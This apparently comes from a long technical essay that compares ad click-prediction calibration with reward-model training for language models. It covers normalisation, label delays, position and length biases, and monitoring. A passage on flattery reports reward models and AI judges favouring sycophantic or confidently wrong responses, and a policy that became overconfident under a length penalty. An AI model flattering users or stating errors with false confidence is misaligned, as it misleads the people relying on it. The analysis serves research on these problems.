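where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting μ removes any constant added for the prompt. Dividing by s removes any scale factor, even one that differs between prompts, so the doubled gaps on coding questions would no longer matter.

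The division also removes real differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, only the sign of the difference remains. Rewards of 0 and 0.1 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 5. If the two responses are almost equally good, the division turns whatever noise separates them into a full-sized training signal.

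In larger groups, the advantages keep the relative spacing of the scores, including any errors in it. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model overrates the last response and gives it 10, the advantages become −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. The error in the last response's score makes training push the third response down instead of up.

Of the two steps, only the division changes what training optimises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows this for rewards that are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the division, training maximises the success rate p on each prompt. When groups are large, the division changes the objective to 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5%, so the same small gain in success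 rate counts more than twice as much on the harder prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and drops the division. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, warns that the division can distort training when the reward scales encode priorities.

Experiments disagree on whether dropping it helps. It raised scores by 0.06 on average in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trained a model to express its uncertainty. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit when training models to call tools with one reward for correctness and another for format.

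GDPO mainly addresses problems that arise when GRPO adds several rewards together before normalising them. Suppose GRPO compares two responses on two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither. The advantages are the same whether the better response earns one reward or both. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, notes that the reward with the larger spread can also dominate the sum, whatever its intended weight. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the weights don't depend on the rewards' original scales.

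| Use of the reward | Constant added for each prompt | All scores doubled | Scores doubled on some prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Optimum under a KL penalty | No effect | Same as halving β | Policy moves further on those prompts |
| GRPO with one reward | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| One reward in an unnormalised sum | No effect | Its weight doubles | Its weight doubles on those prompts |
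| Threshold on a score gap | No effect | Threshold must double too | More pairs pass on those prompts |
| Threshold on a single score | Stricter on some prompts than others | Threshold must double too | Threshold has a different meaning on those prompts |

### A probability is not a value

Calibrating reward gaps before training makes sense only if a larger gap should move the policy more. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so both pairs get the same large gap.

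The priorities reverse if people disagree about the serious case. Suppose 98% of people prefer the corrected spelling, but only 60% prefer the correct drug dose because the error is subtle. A perfectly calibrated reward model would assign a reward gap of 3.9 to the spelling and 0.4 to the dose, so correcting the spelling would earn almost ten times as much additional reward.

Ad auctions avoid this confusion by keeping the probability of a click separate from its value. The second yarn shop has a predicted CTR of 10.4% and bids 80 cents per click. Reward models have no equivalent of the bid, so reinforcement learning treats the gap between two rewards as if it measured how much better one response is than the other.

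Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't determine how much better one response is than another. Suppose two policies differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree on which responses are better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only such data will choose the same policy for both developers, and that policy will be wrong for one of them.

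This would be harmless if training could improve every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum checked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the prompts, so training trades performance on some prompts for performance on others. They also object that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to measure how often people would choose each response. This objection is less convincing, because click predictors also learn from situations that occur only once, by pooling similar ones.

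Calibration is insufficient for this purpose, but it is still useful. Advertisers set their bids outside the click model, and developers can likewise decide outside the reward model that medical prompts count for more. They still need reward gaps to be comparable across topics, because multiplying a chosen weight by a gap of unknown scale leaves the effective weight unknown. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if they differ by one common positive factor and a constant for each prompt. A factor that varies between prompts changes which policy is best.

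Weights may also fail when one goal is much easier than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that models often optimized the easier reward regardless of the weights. To address this, they gave the easier reward only when the more important one had passed a threshold. This enforces the priority, but a threshold on a learned reward works only if a given score keeps the same meaning.

### Learning how strong a preference is

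Asking labellers for the missing value is the direct way to get it. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. The researchers then trained the reward model to make the difference between the two responses' rewards match the stated amount, using squared error instead of the logistic loss.

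In a small experiment, the two candidate policies differed on only three prompts, so the labellers could also judge whole policies. Training on the amounts labellers said they would pay favoured the policy the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on plain choices. In a full training run, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1% respectively. When each pair was weighted by its stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on the amounts did worse on pairs that differed only in style, but that is a reasonable trade for doing better where more is at stake. However, the labellers didn't actually pay, and five people are a small sample for setting a common scale of value.

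Other methods build the strength of a preference into the loss as a margin m:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m).

A larger margin makes the model score the two responses further apart. Developers can use the same margin for every pair, or base it on the difference between two ratings. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss instead multiplies the pair's ordinary loss by the rating difference, so strong preferences count more.

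*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids numerical ratings by asking which of two response pairs has the stronger preference. The current reward gap in the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so these labels provide some of the cross-prompt information that ordinary comparisons lack.

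One test of the idea used DPO on a dataset rated by language models. When weak preferences appeared as often as strong ones, accuracy on test pairs was about 8 percentage points above the nearest alternative. When pairs were drawn at random, strong preferences appeared more often and accuracy was lower, but the policy wrote better responses. Getting more of the weak preferences right can evidently reduce quality where preferences are strong, which is another reason not to judge a reward model by pairwise accuracy alone.

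Margins make a reward model less calibrated. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the calibrated reward gap is 1.1. With a fixed margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.8, which converts to 86%. A developer who trains with margins can't read the gaps as choice probabilities without correcting them. Fang and colleagues compute the margin from how much more readily their own model would generate the chosen response than the rejected one. Their reward model ranked preferences 13% better than a standard one, but this margin reflects the model's confidence and adds no information about stakes.

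### Ads need good ranking too

While reward models lack an absolute scale, click predictors can have a good scale and still rank the ads for a query poorly. Anil and colleagues found that AUC computed within each query tracked their business metrics well, so they added a ranking loss to the logistic loss:

L = α · L_rank + (1 − α) · L_logistic.

The ranking loss L_rank sums −log σ(s_i − s_j) over pairs in which the user clicked ad i but not ad j, where s is the score before the final logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with clicked ads in place of chosen responses. Adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so only L_logistic ties the scores to actual click rates.

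The ranking loss improved AUC per query by 0.81% for about 1% more training compute. Google considers gains above 0.1% significant, and doubling the size of the neural network gained only 0.13%. But the ranking loss biased the predicted probabilities, so Anil and colleagues had to add a strong correction that keeps predictions close to observed click rates on chosen slices of the data. They also describe a version with two outputs, in which the ranking loss helps train the shared layers and a separate logistic output supplies the probability.

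At eBay, Hallman (2026), in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, kept the two models apart. A pointwise model estimates the probability that each item will sell, and a pairwise model ranks the 100 or so best candidates for a search. A small logistic regression then combines them:

logit(p_final) = a · logit(p_initial) + b_rank.

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), a is a learned weight, and b_rank is a learned adjustment for the item's place in the pairwise ranking, with all places beyond 20 treated alike. The formula doesn't use the pairwise scores, which can shift whenever someone retrains that model and aren't comparable between searches. Across searches, their AUC was more than 10% below the pointwise model's, although the pairwise model is better at ordering items within a search. Reward scores can be similarly hard to compare across prompts, because adding the same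 constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the training loss.

eBay's previous system multiplied powers of the two scores together, which gave good rankings but no usable probabilities. In a two-week live test, replacing it with the pointwise model alone raised one measure of ad revenue by 1.35% but lowered two measures of user engagement by 0.77% and 5.45%. In a separate three-week test, the pointwise model with the ranking adjustment raised the same revenue measure by 1.52% and the engagement measures by 2.76% and 1.48%.

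The adjustment raised the mean percentage error across ten bins by about 35% compared with the pointwise model alone, although another measure of calibration error was similar. Hallman accepted this because the pointwise model alone had hurt users, and planned to test a further calibration step. A developer who needs both to choose a good response and to decide when to abstain could similarly use pairwise scores to rank the responses to each prompt, and a second model, trained on labels such as good and bad, to estimate whether the best one is good enough.

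## Labels that are late, biased or aimed at the wrong thing

Calibration compares predictions with labels, so a perfectly calibrated model can still give misleading predictions if the labels are poor. Ad teams have worked on this problem for years, and some of their fixes also work for preference data. Others depend on things an ad platform can do and a reward model developer can't.

### Waiting for the click

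An ad platform can record a click when it happens, but it has to decide how long to wait before counting a showing without a click as a negative. He, Pan and colleagues at Facebook recorded a negative if no click arrived within a fixed window after the showing. A longer window delays training, but a shorter one labels more late clicks as negatives. If 10% of showings eventually get a click and a fifth of those clicks come after the window closes, the log shows a click rate of 8%. A model trained on that log will predict 8% and look perfectly calibrated on any test data that uses the same window.

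Clicks on an ad take seconds to arrive, but *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) puts the delay before a sale at hours or days, and Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) mentions delays of up to a month. To handle this, Chapelle trains a second model that predicts the delay, alongside the one that predicts the sale.

The first model estimates f, the probability that a user who clicked will ever buy. The second assumes that buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, which makes the average delay 1/λ. Both f and λ depend on the features of the case. A sale that came d days after the click adds this to the loss:

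−log f − log λ + λd.

If the user hasn't bought after t days, there are two possible reasons. Either the user will never buy, which has probability 1 − f, or the user will buy later, which has probability f · exp(−λt). The loss is the negative log of their sum:

−log[1 − f + f · exp(−λt)].

Suppose f is 10% and the average delay is 5 days. A day after the click, 82% of eventual buyers still haven't bought, so the lack of a sale lowers the chance of an eventual one only from 10% to 8.3%. After 15 days without a sale, the chance is about 0.6%. In training, a click with no sale after one day pushes f down about a sixth as hard as a definite negative would, and a click with no sale after 15 days pushes it down about 94% as hard. The platform therefore doesn't need a cutoff. After training, it discards the delay model and predicts with f alone.

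The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and change over time. If buyers take longer than the delay model assumes, it will count them as non-buyers too early and f will be too low.

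Twitter took a different approach, because even a five-minute delay in updating its models could badly hurt their performance. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe a system that logs every showing as a negative immediately and adds a second, positive record if a click arrives. The false negative stays in the data. If 1,000 showings get 400 clicks, the log has 1,000 negatives and 400 positives, so its click rate b is 28.6%, not 40%. But each click leaves exactly one false negative behind, so a simple formula recovers the true rate:

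p = b / (1 − b).

In this example, the corrected rate is 0.286/0.714, or 40%. The uncorrected error is small for rare events (a true rate of 1% becomes 0.99%) and large for common ones. The same correction can go into the loss by weighting positives by 1 + p and negatives by (1 − p)(1 + p), using the model's current prediction as an estimate of p.

In a week-long live test, both versions raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55% over the uncorrected loss, and a measure of CTR by 23%. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the revenue gain may be smaller in normal operation. Chapelle's method did less well in Twitter's offline tests. With a neural network, log loss was 7.8% lower than always predicting the average rate for the uncorrected model, 12.1% lower for Chapelle's method and 13.6% lower for the simple formula. With logistic regression on a public dataset of sales, Chapelle's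 loss and the ordinary one performed almost equally well.

### Judgments made too early

Labellers usually compare two AI responses within minutes. They can't know whether the code will still work next month or whether the advice will turn out well, so the label records which response looked better at the time. Late sales eventually appear in an ad log, but a preference dataset has no field for later outcomes, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

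A coding assistant with access to a project's history could use Chapelle's model with few changes. The event would be a programmer reverting the assistant's code. A day without a revert would be weak evidence that the code was good, and two months without one would be much stronger evidence.

Delayed outcomes are harder to handle for advice, because delay models assume that the platform will see the event if it happens, and few people come back to report how a job negotiation went. A user who doesn't report back may have succeeded, failed or changed plans, and waiting longer doesn't show which. The developer would have to ask a sample of users some weeks later, and hope that those who reply resemble those who don't.

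Early behaviour can partly replace a late label. *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model with Post-Click Information in Recommender Systems* finds that what users do after a click helps predict a purchase before it happens. Similarly, a developer could track whether a user runs the code an AI wrote or asks the same question again. The user reactions that Peng and colleagues trained on are also early signals. Developers still need to check such signals against some later outcomes, because a user can be happy with code that fails the following week.

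### Separating an ad from its position

An ad at the top of the page gets more clicks than the same ad lower down. Google's model therefore has one part for the ad's quality and another for its display. Anil and colleagues write the prediction as

predicted CTR = τ(Q · U).

A large network turns the ad and the query into a list of numbers, Q. A much smaller one turns the position, formatting and images into another list, U. The system multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and applies a function τ to get the click estimate. Q doesn't depend on the display, so the system computes it once per ad and can then try hundreds of displays with little extra computation.

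This split doesn't guarantee that each part learns the right thing. The auction puts ads with high predicted CTRs at the top, so good ads and good positions are correlated in the log. Anil and colleagues imagine two models trained on such data, one that wrongly attributes most clicks to position and one that correctly attributes them to relevance. Both make the same predictions for good ads at the top of the page, but the first undervalues good ads in low positions, so it will show fewer ads.

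Only unusual placements can show which model is right. Google adds a term to the loss that pushes the average error towards zero on chosen slices of the data, such as high-CTR ads at the bottom of the page. In one test, this cut the error on three such slices by 15%, 75% and 43%, while the overall loss rose by only 0.03%. It also made retraining more predictable, reducing by 85% the difference in how many ads two retrained models showed.

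### The order of two responses

The closest counterpart to ad position is the order in which a labeller sees two responses, because changing the order doesn't change the responses themselves. Developers can randomise the order without extra work.

The order of the responses seems to have little effect on people's choices. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used random orders, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. All three AI judges leaned towards the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) leaned towards the first. Averaged over five criteria, they chose the first slot both before and after the responses were swapped in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second slot both times in 4.2%. The bias can be much larger. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*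 (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices across 27 runs, mostly with older models, and the median was 40%. Because the direction varies from judge to judge, no fixed correction will work for all of them.

Randomising the order of the two responses stops the bias from favouring either one, but it still adds noise. Suppose an AI judge would pick response A 90% of the time on content, but decides 40% of its choices by order alone. With random order, A wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74% of the time. A reward model calibrated to these labels will learn a score gap of about 1.0 instead of 2.2. Asking the judge twice, once in each order, and dropping the inconsistent answers avoids this. But it doubles the number of judge calls and tends to remove close pairs, which a reward model needs to learn small gaps.

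A reward model that scores one response at a time can't be biased by this order, but it can be biased by the order of items within a single text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer around the list. All five were sensitive to its position, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

### Length and formatting

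Length is harder to separate from quality than position is. Google can move an ad up the page without changing its text, but making a response 200 words longer changes its content. The added words might be padding or an explanation the user needed.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came close to a controlled test. A language model rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon. It then rewrote the results to undo the change, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority view served as the label.

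The preference models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. The preference for structure is less worrying, because people liked structure too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the models went against the majority in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, but the figure is a rate of disagreement and doesn't involve the models' probabilities. Some of the disagreement is ordinary noise, since Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed about 37% of the time in Bai and colleagues' study.

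The consistent lean in one direction is better evidence of bias. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. The training data may be partly responsible. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the version with more of the feature was always the rejected one. Disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often the models and people chose such responses fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

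Attempts to remove a bias can also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths problems, pairing incorrect answers (184 words on average) with either short correct answers (171 words) or padded correct ones (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Length bias also varies in direction among AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less.

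Reward models need a test set that works like Google's good ads at the bottom of the page. *BiasReducer* (2026) built one from about 140,000 votes by chatbot users. It kept pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting, but the user preferred the other. A reward model that relies on length will do badly on these pairs. The set is unsuitable for checking calibration because it includes only cases in which the shorter response won. A model that correctly gives short responses a 40% chance of beating such longer ones would look badly underconfident. A calibration check needs all the pairs with that difference in length, whichever response won.

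### When removing one bias feeds another

Even a successful correction on test pairs can fail once a policy trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a charge for length from the reward:

new reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8. A token is a word or part of one.

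| | No length charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate, probably because hedging takes words. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, which is large on a scale where a 2-point gap already means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so a smaller one might do less damage.

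Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show which happened, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. The effect of a corrected reward depends on what the starting model tends to write, so the same reward can help one policy and harm another. They recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-n or a short training run with at least two starting models, then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

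This weakens the case for copying Google's split, which works in advertising because the platform controls the display and can observe the same ad in several positions. A reward model could have separate outputs for length and quality, but the policy determines both together, and training will push it towards whatever scores highest on the combined reward.

### Clickbait and flattery

A label can also be accurate, prompt and free of display effects, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose 12% of people who see a sensational headline click on it, and 1% of those clicks lead to a sale. A plain headline gets clicks from 6%, and 5% of those clicks lead to a sale. Per 1,000 showings, the sensational headline brings 1.2 sales and the plain one brings 3. A perfectly calibrated click model will still score the sensational headline twice as high.

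Advertising has two defences against this. Platforms can predict sales as well as clicks, and *Display advertising* (2017) cites an experiment on Yahoo data in which the probability of a sale was a better guide to profitability than the probability of a click. Advertisers also learn what their clicks are worth and can lower their bids. Recommender systems have no bids, and some platforms survey users about whether they were satisfied with what they saw.

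The equivalent of clickbait in preference data is a response that pleases the labeller without being better. The best-known example is flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Fein and colleagues tested for a simple form of flattery. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, added a suggested answer from the user, and measured how often the model favoured the user's suggestion.

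| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a model can't simply ignore agreement. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the model's internal signal for agreement, but couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

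AI labels may make flattery worse. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the more flattering response about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. If a developer replaced human labellers with such judges, the reward model would be well calibrated to the judges' labels but would overestimate how often people prefer the more flattering response.

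The other main risk is that reward models reward confident errors. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the one without the hedge higher. Bai and colleagues' reward model also scored a polished falsehood above an honest "I don't know".

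The equivalent of predicting sales would be to have someone with the time and knowledge to check the response add a second label for whether it was true or useful. This costs far more than a quick comparison, but even a small checked sample can show how often raters making quick comparisons prefer confident errors, and on which topics.

### Disagreement as information

Clicks are noisy, so ad platforms predict how often people will click rather than what the majority will do. If 10% of people click on an ad, the platform wants to predict 10%, not "no click". Preference datasets often label each pair by majority vote, so a pair that splits annotators 63 to 37 becomes a win for one response. A model calibrated to that label will overstate how much people agree.

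Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the split and represent it with several reward functions. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt x and every pair of responses A and B,

Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)] = the share of annotators who prefer A to B.

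The term 1[…] is 1 if that reward function prefers A and 0 otherwise. With four equally weighted functions, three should prefer A when 75% of people do. Only the direction of each function's score gap matters, not its size.

A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 75%, but training one policy on its reward pushes the policy towards the majority's choice, especially when the KL penalty is weak. Halpern and colleagues would instead train a separate policy for each reward function. A system could then show users several answers, choose the policy that suits a particular user, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

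The method needs several annotators per pair, but not their identities. If half of the annotators prefer short answers about cooking and half prefer formal answers about law, anonymous votes can't show whether the two groups are the same people, so many different sets of reward functions would fit the data equally well.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known vote shares, but a small set can be approximately calibrated. If k annotators drawn at random each had their own reward function, the average squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, however large the population.

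Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. The first is fitted to the vote shares, each later one is fitted to the remaining errors, and all the weights are readjusted after each addition. On four datasets, two to four functions had a lower squared error than any single function that casts a yes-or-no vote on each pair could achieve. This is a weak baseline, because on a 63–37 split a yes-or-no vote must be off by at least 37 points, while an ordinary reward model can predict 63%. The experiment shows that a few functions can represent disagreement, but not that they predict it better than one calibrated Bradley–Terry model.

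Pairwise calibration also treats mistakes and differences of taste alike. If 30% of annotators prefer a confidently stated wrong drug dose because they can't spot the error, a calibrated set of reward functions gives 30% of its weight to functions that rank the wrong dose higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing extreme functions worsens calibration only slightly, but this wouldn't solve the problem. They measure extremeness by how often a function's rankings differ from the population's overall, and a function that is wrong about drug doses may match most people's preferences on everything else.

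## Monitoring predictions as new data arrive

A model trained on good labels can still become less accurate as users, ads and policies change. Google's method for detecting this needs few extra resources because it reuses predictions and labels the system already produces.

### Testing on each example before training on it

The gradient for a training example is prediction minus outcome, so the trainer has to make a prediction before it can learn from the example. McMahan and colleagues save that prediction and use it to test the model. This practice, called progressive validation, uses each example for testing before using it for training.

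Scoring each example before training on it tests the model under the same conditions as serving a query, when it has trained only on earlier data. It also lets all of the data be used for both training and testing, so no separate test set is needed. Small improvements matter at Google's scale, and detecting them takes very large samples. Anil and colleagues kept the method after the switch to neural networks, and their models read the log in chronological order. On a shuffled log, a model could learn from the afternoon's clicks before predicting the morning's, which would make the test too easy.

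McMahan and colleagues add up the results hourly and compute several metrics, both overall and for slices such as countries, query topics and page layouts. A small overall gain may combine a large gain in one country with a loss in another. There are hundreds of sensible ways to slice the data, so they built a dashboard called GridViz, with a row for each model and a column for each slice. Wider columns represent slices with more ad showings. Each cell's colour shows how the model compares with a baseline, so an engineer can spot one bad cell among hundreds without reading any numbers.

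### Comparing models on the same data

The cells compare models because log loss depends on the base rate as well as on the predictions. Click rates differ between countries and queries, so the average click rate changes during the day as the mix of traffic changes. If it rises from 2% in the morning to 3% in the evening, the log loss of a model that predicts both rates exactly still rises from 0.098 to 0.135.

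Facebook uses normalized entropy to account for changes in how hard clicks are to predict. McMahan and colleagues report the percentage change in loss from a baseline model, and only compare losses computed on exactly the same examples. If the baseline's loss is 0.098 in the morning and 0.135 in the evening, and a new model's is 0.097 and 0.1336, the new model's loss is about 1% lower both times. Comparing the models on the same examples largely cancels out differences in difficulty between morning and evening.

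A fault that affects both models can cancel out in the percentage change between them. If they train on the same corrupted log, the change may stay near zero while both get worse. The dashboard therefore also needs absolute measures, such as the calibration ratio and the click rate.

### When the labels break

He, Pan and colleagues at Facebook describe one such fault. Their system joins a stream of ad showings to a stream of clicks, so if the click stream stalls, every showing is labelled as not clicked. A model trained on this data predicts almost no clicks, every ad's estimated value in the auction falls close to zero, and the system may show fewer ads.

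Log loss would make this failure look like an improvement. A model that predicts 2% has a loss of 0.098 when 2% of showings get clicks, but only 0.020 when all the labels are negative. The loss falls by 79% in the hour the stream stalls, and a new model that adapts faster to the false labels will beat the baseline. Facebook suggests checking the data before the model learns from them, and disconnecting the trainer automatically if the data's distribution changes abruptly.

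Reward model developers can do this more easily, because preference labels arrive in batches that can wait a day. If the interface shows responses in random order, people should choose the first one about half the time. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, that share would fall outside 45–55% by chance less than once in 500 batches, so a result outside this range probably means that a button, a script or an AI judge is broken. It is also worth checking each supplier separately, because *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of language models, notes that model performance could differ markedly between annotation platforms and vendors.

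Cut-offs can also apply to the reward model's scores, which need no labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for Meta's social apps. Before releasing a version, the team measures how often the reward model prefers the new version's responses to the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users but 43.7% on internal prompts. In a live test, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

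That cut-off is based mainly on one failure, and a policy that really was much better would also trigger it. Crossing it is a reason to collect human labels before release, but doesn't prove that the policy is bad. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching other such signals, including the distribution of scores, disagreement between graders, and responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks.

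### Separating a better model from a lucky one

Training the same neural network twice gives two different models, so a new design can beat the baseline by luck. *Calibration-then-Calculation* (Fan, Si and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this luck to the constant in the network's last layer. Click models often train for a single pass over the data, which may leave the constant slightly too high or too low. This shifts every prediction and adds noise to the log loss.

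Their fix takes three steps:

1. Set aside a small part of the test data.
2. On that part, find the constant c that minimises the log loss of the shifted predictions q = σ(logit(p) − c). The shifted predictions then add up to the actual number of clicks.
3. Apply the same c to the rest of the test data and compute the log loss there.

They tested this on 10 million ad showings, using 2% of the data to fit c and 18% to measure the final loss. They trained each design 60 times and counted how often a single run of the better design beat a single run of the worse one.

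| Comparison | Ordinary log loss | After fitting c |
|---|---|---|
| All features against some removed (dense) | 81.8% | 88.8% |
| DCN against DCNMix (two network designs) | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepFM against DCNMix | 84.8% | 93.4% |
| With batch normalisation against without | 80.2% | 89.7% |

The average loss barely changed, but its standard deviation across runs fell by roughly 15–40%. However, the adjusted loss doesn't reflect whether a design gets the average prediction right, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. An ad platform should therefore use the adjusted loss to choose between designs and continue to track the calibration ratio as well.

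This exact fix does nothing for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because a constant added to every score cancels in the score gap. The overall scale of the gaps may vary between training runs, though. A developer could fit one multiplier on a small set of pairs and compute the log loss on the rest, but this would hide any real improvement in scale. It is unclear whether this would reduce the noise as much as the original fix does for click models.

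Some differences between runs don't appear in average metrics at all. Anil and colleagues found that two identically trained models could have the same average accuracy but make different predictions for individual ads, and so lead to different auction results. They measure this with the relative prediction difference:

Δ = (1/M) Σ_i |p_i,1 − p_i,2| / [(p_i,1 + p_i,2)/2].

If one model predicts a 9% chance of a click and the other predicts 11%, they differ by 20% of their average, which is about the largest difference found between the deep networks. Averaging three networks reduced the difference from 17% to 12%, and a smoother activation function brought it below 10% with a single network. Reward model developers can run a similar check without any labels by training a model twice and counting how often the two versions prefer different responses.

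### Scoring preference pairs before training on them

The same routine works for reward models. Before training on each new batch of labelled pairs, the developer scores the batch with the current reward model and with an older one as a baseline, and saves the results.

*Llama 2* describes an early version of this. Meta collected preference labels weekly and held back 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. According to the report, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when it hasn't been trained on responses from the latest policy, so Meta gathered new comparisons with that policy before each round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds, with harder prompts as the policy improved.

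Nie and colleagues provide the clearest figures. They trained four reward models on growing amounts of data and tested each on four batches from late 2024. These are the accuracies on existing conversations that annotators read and judged:

| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
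| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The equivalent of progressive validation here is each model's accuracy on the next batch, which was 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9%. On batches from periods already in its training data, every model scored above 71%. If some of those test pairs were also training pairs, memorisation may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who tested only on those batches would have greatly overestimated how well the model could judge the next month's responses. On conversations that annotators held with the chatbot themselves, accuracy on the next batch was 50–55%, barely better than guessing.

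Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy on all the data combined rose from 65.2% to 74.6%, which they take as evidence of steady progress. But the later models had trained on more of the batches in that combined data, which would raise their accuracy even if they were no better at judging new data.

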